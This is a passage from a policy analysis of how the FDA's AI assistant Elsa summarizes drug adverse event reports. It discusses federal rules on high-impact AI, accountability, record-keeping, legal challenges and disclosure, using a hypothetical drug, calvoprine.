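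On 8 September HHS named Jared Seehafer as the FDA's first deputy commissioner for technology and AI. He is to be the agency's senior leader in both areas and help set its overall strategy. At the end of November Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced that Sara Brenner would become acting commissioner (CBS News, *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*). She replaces Kyle Diamantas, whose resignation takes effect on 4 December (BioSpace, *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*).

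This turnover makes written rules more important. Makary sometimes announced policy changes in journal articles or at press conferences, and Diamantas later confirmed that these informal statements were not official policy. If an official promises human review only in a speech, the agency may drop that promise after the official leaves.

Even with stable leadership, it would be hard to assign blame for the isoniazid error. The reviewer who approved the summary, the person who changed the prompt, the managers who set the workload and the Signatory Authority all had a part in it. A fair procedure would hold each of them responsible for what they could control. The FDA did not set out any such division of responsibility in its announcements of Elsa and AEMS.

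A patient harmed by the error would probably have trouble suing the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some lawsuits over federal employees' negligence, excludes decisions that involve policy judgment. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court held that this exclusion doesn't cover an employee's violation of a specific, mandatory rule. A reviewer who ignored a binding instruction to open every report might expose the government to more legal risk than one who didn't fully follow a general request to verify the summary. Agencies therefore have an incentive to keep their instructions vague. It is unsettled how courts would apply the exclusion to an AI summary.

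### The federal rule on high-impact AI

The main federal rule on agencies' own use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued it on 3 April 2025. The memorandum was still in force in late August 2026, when the government's personnel office based new advice on it. The later change of name to "super intelligence" shouldn't exempt any tool from it.

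The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" uses of AI, in which the output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant, binding, material or legal effects. The areas covered include human health and safety, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*.

OMB also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact. The health examples in Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* are:

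- medically relevant functions of medical devices
- patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment
- the allocation of care under public insurance
- control of health insurance costs and underwriting

These examples do not include drug safety monitoring. But the list is not exhaustive, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out, so the general definition still applies to a summary of an adverse event report.

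For a high-impact use, an agency has to follow seven minimum practices:

- test the AI before deployment
- assess its likely impact in writing
- monitor its performance and any harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide for human oversight, intervention and accountability
- offer remedies or appeals to people it affects
- seek feedback from users and the public

Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. They can waive a practice, but Brookings notes that they must now disclose any waiver publicly. An agency must stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the requirements and has no waiver.

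These practices would fill several gaps in what is known about Elsa. Testing and monitoring should produce error rates, and an impact assessment would have to consider what happens if a summary is wrong. The agency might not have to publish the results, though.

A second OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), could help staff who find mistakes. It concerns the purchase of language models, which should be truthful and ideologically neutral. By 11 March 2026, agencies had to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate these principles. A fabricated hospital admission is untrue, so a reviewer could arguably report it this way. But the memorandum was written mainly to address political bias, so agencies may not treat an ordinary summarizing error as a violation. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends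 it.

### Can a summary be a "principal basis"?

The FDA could argue that a summary is never a principal basis for a safety decision, because an official makes the decision and considers much other evidence. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for federal agencies, gave the most detailed federal answer to this argument on 27 August 2026, when it explained how M-25-21 applies to hiring.

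Agencies can use AI to summarize job applications without the use becoming high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* describes this requirement as reading the record "rather than relying solely on the AI summary". Human review doesn't by itself lower the classification, and MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that if officials approve the output without independently reviewing the record, the output counts as a principal basis for the decision.

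OPM ruled out approving a summary without reading its source, even though it was urging agencies to use more AI. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that agencies had been "overly cautious" and had too often treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact, according to Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026).

OPM has no authority over drug safety, and its advice doesn't bind the FDA. But it was interpreting the same words, and a summary of a job application resembles a summary of an adverse event report. Applied to calvoprine, its reading would give these results:

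| How staff use the output | Is it a principal basis? |
|---|---|
| A reviewer reads the full narrative, rates the case and keeps the summary as a reminder | No |
| A reviewer rates the case from the summary alone | Yes for the rating, but its effect on the final decision may be small |
| A reviewer sets a report aside after reading only the summary | Yes for setting it aside, but one report may not have a significant effect |
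| A Signal Identifier closes the file because Elsa found no relevant reports | Yes, if nobody else searched the database |
| An official signs a label change after staff have read all 20 reports | No |

Cases are difficult when a summary settles one step and the final decision comes much later. Suppose reviewers read 12 of the 20 calvoprine reports in full and know the other 8 only from summaries. The 12 reports might be enough to justify a warning about liver injury, in which case the AI output would not be a principal basis for the warning. But if the advice to test for a full year depends on one of the other 8, that report's summary is a principal basis for the advice. A single label can contain several decisions, and AI output may be a principal basis for only one of them.

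Decisions not to act are even harder to classify, and no law or court decision settles whether they count as high-impact. Closing a signal file doesn't change a label or bind anyone, but it can leave patients exposed to a risk for years. The definition of high-impact includes human health and safety, which supports counting the closure. However, the staff member closes only the current file and can open another if new reports arrive.

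Under OPM's reading, a classification can also become outdated. An agency classifies a use before or soon after staff begin it, but whether the output is a principal basis depends on what staff do every day. The FDA could in good faith classify summaries as not high-impact because reviewers open the reports. If a growing caseload later led reviewers to stop, the summaries would become high-impact even if the software hadn't changed. An audit of how often reviewers open the reports would show whether the original classification was still correct.

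Classifying summaries as high-impact wouldn't prohibit them. OPM stresses this for hiring, and also says that agencies must regularly validate tools that are not high-impact. The FDA would have to either have someone read each report before relying on its summary or apply the seven minimum practices. In a large first screening, where nobody has time to read every report, the minimum practices are more realistic.

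### What the public inventory shows

The 2024 HHS inventory of AI uses includes ratings for the duplicate finder and the tool for querying vaccine reports, but those ratings don't show whether the FDA considers either tool "high-impact". They use the categories OMB set under the previous administration, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", which M-25-21 replaced with "high-impact". The ratings don't cover Elsa, which didn't exist yet.

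Newer inventories may not show every use either. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB accepts that it isn't practical for agencies to list each use of commercial off-the-shelf products. Agencies can certify that such uses exist, but they must list any high-impact use individually. If an agency decides that an off-the-shelf tool isn't high-impact, the tool can therefore go without both the extra safeguards and a separate public entry.

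Elsa may not count as off the shelf, because a consulting firm built it for the FDA around a commercial model. But a single entry for a general assistant could still cover tasks as different as drafting emails and summarizing reports of deaths. A separate entry for each task, with its own classification and a short reason for it, would be more useful to outsiders.

The number of AI uses an agency reports reveals little about their risk. Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, up nearly 70 percent in a year, and HHS listed the most, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies differed substantially in how many they disclosed as high-impact. Some of the growth came from changes in counting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to more comprehensive reporting. PharmaVoice cites a Bipartisan Policy Center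 study in which the FDA's reported uses rose by 148 percent, but that figure doesn't show how many of those uses affect safety decisions.

### What the FDA expects from companies

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. The guidance covers the period after approval as well as clinical trials. Under the draft, a company should first define the question it wants to answer and the "context of use", meaning exactly what the AI will do and what other evidence will be available. It should then judge the risk, plan how to show that the model is credible, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is good enough.

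The risk depends on the model's influence, which is how much its output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. The influence would be low if a manufacturer used AI to sort the calvoprine narratives and experts then read all of them, but high if the AI's summaries were the only account of the cases. The consequence would be serious in both cases, because a missed liver risk can kill patients.

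The guidance was still a draft in February 2026, when FDA staff discussed it at a meeting on rare diseases. This comes from Citizen Portal's *FDA outlines AI governance, pilots* (2026), an AI-written summary with a notice that it may contain mistakes. Draft guidance doesn't bind companies, and final guidance normally describes the agency's current thinking without creating new legal duties.

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly issued ten principles for good AI practice in drug development and safety monitoring. They include a clear context of use, documentation of data, monitoring over the life of a system and plain information for users. Another principle, especially relevant to summaries, is that developers should assess the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. For the calvoprine reports, this would mean counting the model's omissions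 and testing whether reviewers catch them.

The FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. In a discussion paper published while Diamantas was acting commissioner, it asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before a device goes on sale and monitoring afterward. Elsa is an office tool, not a device, but the agency would have to answer the same questions about it.

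The table compares the draft guidance with what the FDA's announcements and its 2024 poster contain about AI summaries:

| Topic | Expected from a company | Published by the FDA about its summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A specific question and context of use | "Summarizing adverse events", as one example of what Elsa can do |
| Risk | An assessment of the model's influence and the consequence of an error | No assessment for this use |
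| Performance | A test plan and a report of the results | A small test of four older models, with no error rate |
| Later changes | A plan to monitor the model and reassess it after changes | No test results from before or after the switch to Gemini |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FDA. Companies usually give the agency their test results in confidence, so the public doesn't see those either, and the FDA may have similar documents for Elsa in its files. The important difference is that an outside body can examine and reject a company's evidence, while the FDA largely checks itself.

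### One standard or two

The best argument for a single standard is that when a summary omits a positive rechallenge, patients face the same risk whether the manufacturer or the FDA wrote it. The FDA has already worked out what it considers good evidence for an AI model, so it could apply the same criteria to Elsa without a new theory. Doing so would also make the agency more credible when it rejects a company's inadequate test.

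Some differences are reasonable, however. A manufacturer may profit if its AI makes a drug look safer, and the FDA has no such financial interest. An FDA reviewer can usually open the original report, whereas the agency may have no practical way to check everything behind a company's analysis. The draft guidance excludes AI that only makes internal work more efficient and doesn't affect patient safety or the reliability of results. Fully documenting every use of Elsa would take time that an understaffed agency needs to review reports.

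That exclusion suggests a reasonable dividing line. Reviewers who use Elsa to shorten an email, or to find a passage before reading it, are saving time on internal work, but those who rate a case from a summary are using AI to help produce the evidence. The FDA could keep the requirements light for the first kind of work and hold the second to the standard it asks of companies. The argument about financial interest does little to weaken the case for that standard, because silent errors mostly come from how models work and don't require a motive.

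### Advice from CIOMS and European regulators

The 2025 CIOMS report, which gives international guidance on drug-safety monitoring, takes a similar approach. Its principles include human oversight, transparency, and governance and accountability. It recommends adapting oversight to the risk, so that a person approves each output for some tasks and only monitors the system for others. Under this approach, the FDA would have to justify its level of oversight separately for weekly screening and for causality assessment.

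In a report that has no legal force, CIOMS advises organizations to be transparent about what a system is for, how they tested it and where it may fail. For accountability, it advises them to assign responsibilities throughout the system's life, from design to routine use. For an AI summary, someone would be answerable for the prompt and someone else for the checks, so the last reviewer would not be solely responsible.

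In 2024 two European bodies, the EMA and the Heads of Medicines Agencies, a network of national regulators, also published principles for their staff on using language models in regulatory work. Under these principles, staff should protect confidential information when they write prompts, think critically about the output and cross-check it, keep learning how to use the tools, and know whom to consult when they have concerns. The agencies should define which uses they allow, provide training and monitor the risks.

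The European principles are closer to the FDA's situation than the guidance for companies, because they cover people who assess medicines for a government. Much of their content resembles Elsa's disclaimer and the training that HHS has mentioned. The main addition is that the agency itself is responsible for deciding where the tools belong. But the principles don't set an error rate or specify how thoroughly to cross-check a summary, so a regulator could follow them and still miss most omissions.

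### Whether a summary is a federal record

Nobody can investigate an error in an AI-written summary if the summary no longer exists. The Federal Records Act defines records as information in any form that an agency makes or receives in its public business and keeps, or should keep, as evidence of its decisions and activities or for its informational value. The definition doesn't depend on whether a person or a program wrote the text.

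A separate, more specific FDA regulation requires the administrative file on a significant decision to document the basis for the decision, including relevant reviews and memoranda, and the recommendations of the employees responsible. Written documents in the file must carry a date and the author's signature. If a reviewer copies an Elsa summary into the calvoprine review and signs it, the text clearly becomes part of a record. The reviewer is then its author for official purposes, even if the reviewer changed nothing.

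The status of the other material is less certain:

| Material | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Summary copied into a signed review | A record |
| Summary that persuaded a reviewer to set a report aside | Probably a record if it is the only evidence of the reason, but unsettled |
| Prompt and model version | Arguably needed to understand the summary, but unsettled |
| Draft that the reviewer corrected | Depends on whether others used it and whether it contains unique information |
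| Summary that nobody used | Probably of little lasting value |

Federal regulations on working files require agencies to keep a draft as a record if its author circulated it for official purposes and it adds something important to an understanding of the decision. These rules assume that an employee writes a draft and shares it with colleagues, so they don't fit well when a program generates a draft for one person and then produces a different version on request.

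The National Archives, which approves how long agencies keep their files, lets them destroy many intermediate records once they no longer need them. The FDA could follow the law and still delete an AI's original summary before an auditor discovers an error in it. Auditors reviewing a past safety decision would need the summary, the prompt and the model version for as long as the decision remains in effect, which may be decades. The FDA could set that retention period itself, without waiting for Congress or a court.

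### What a manufacturer could contest

A company can contest a label change before going to court. When the FDA notifies a drug's maker of new safety information that belongs on the label, the company has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is needed. The two sides then discuss the response. If they don't agree, the FDA can order a change, and the company can appeal the order within the agency. Withdrawing approval normally requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

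The calvoprine manufacturer would have an advantage over other outsiders because it sent the FDA many of the adverse event reports and could compare its own copies with the agency's description. If the man who also took isoniazid had reported his jaundice to the company, its staff would probably notice that the FDA had overlooked the isoniazid. They would have more difficulty checking reports that patients and hospitals sent only to the FDA.

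If the dispute reached a court, the judge would ask whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court requires agencies to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for their choices. Courts generally review the record the agency had when it decided. They don't usually question officials about how they reached their conclusions unless there is strong evidence of bad faith or the record is inadequate.

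The record would include the signed review and the memorandum, but the company might never see the prompt or the first draft. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency can omit documents that reveal its internal deliberations. The FDA could argue that a reviewer's exchange with Elsa is part of those deliberations. The company could reply that a summary of a report describes facts, not opinions, and that the agency relied on it. No court appears to have decided the question.

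Proving that AI made a mistake would not automatically win the case, because courts disregard errors that made no difference. The legal test is whether the evidence supports the decision, regardless of which program summarized it. The warning about calvoprine would probably stand if the isoniazid error were corrected, but the advice to test for a full year would be much more vulnerable.

An error that hides a risk is much harder to challenge. If a summary omitted a positive rechallenge and the FDA closed the calvoprine file, the manufacturer would have no reason to complain, and patients would not know that the file existed. Patients could petition the agency to act if they found other evidence. But in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they can't review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. It is unsettled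 whether that presumption would apply to closing a safety file. Companies have the motive and the means to expose errors that exaggerate a drug's risks, so the agency's own audits matter most for errors that hide them.

### What disclosure could add

Anyone can request FDA documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can withhold internal deliberations if disclosure would cause foreseeable harm, and it must protect patients' privacy and companies' trade secrets. A requester might receive the final review without the prompt or drafts, and the adverse event reports could be too heavily redacted to check a summary against.

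The FDA also uses AI to process these requests. Skadden reports that Elsa helps staff with redaction and with determining, for example, whether a company has publicly acknowledged an application. Such a tool could wrongly redact the sentence that shows what a summary omitted, and someone who has never seen the original would see no sign of either error.

Advance information about the FDA's own use of AI would prevent some of these difficulties. The agency promises such information in *FDA and Super Intelligence* (FDA, 2026), a web page for companies, researchers and the public. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that transparency was still lacking. If regulators use AI to assist reviewers, she said, "it's good practice for industry to know what these uses look like". Companies could then prepare their data in a form that both the reviewer and the software can read correctly.

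The FDA could publish each AI tool's permitted uses, audited error rate and date of last major change. The review document for each safety decision could state which cases staff had assessed from AI summaries and whether anyone had read the full reports. The quarterly list of potential signals that Congress requires could link to this statement once the FDA has evaluated a signal.

A bare notice that "AI assisted this review" would add little. If most staff use Elsa for something, nearly every document would carry the notice, and readers would ignore it. A sentence such as "Reviewers read all 20 reports in full" would be more informative, whether or not AI had produced a summary.

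Disclosure also has drawbacks. A manufacturer could use any mention of AI to delay a justified warning, even if the summaries were correct. Staff might avoid a helpful tool, or not report using it, for fear of criticism. Error rates can be misleading if one office looks harder for mistakes than another. These problems are reasons to publish the method along with the figures and to keep patients' details out of them, but they don't justify hiding whether a person read the reports. The FDA needs that information for its own retrospective reviews anyway, so recording it would take little extra work.
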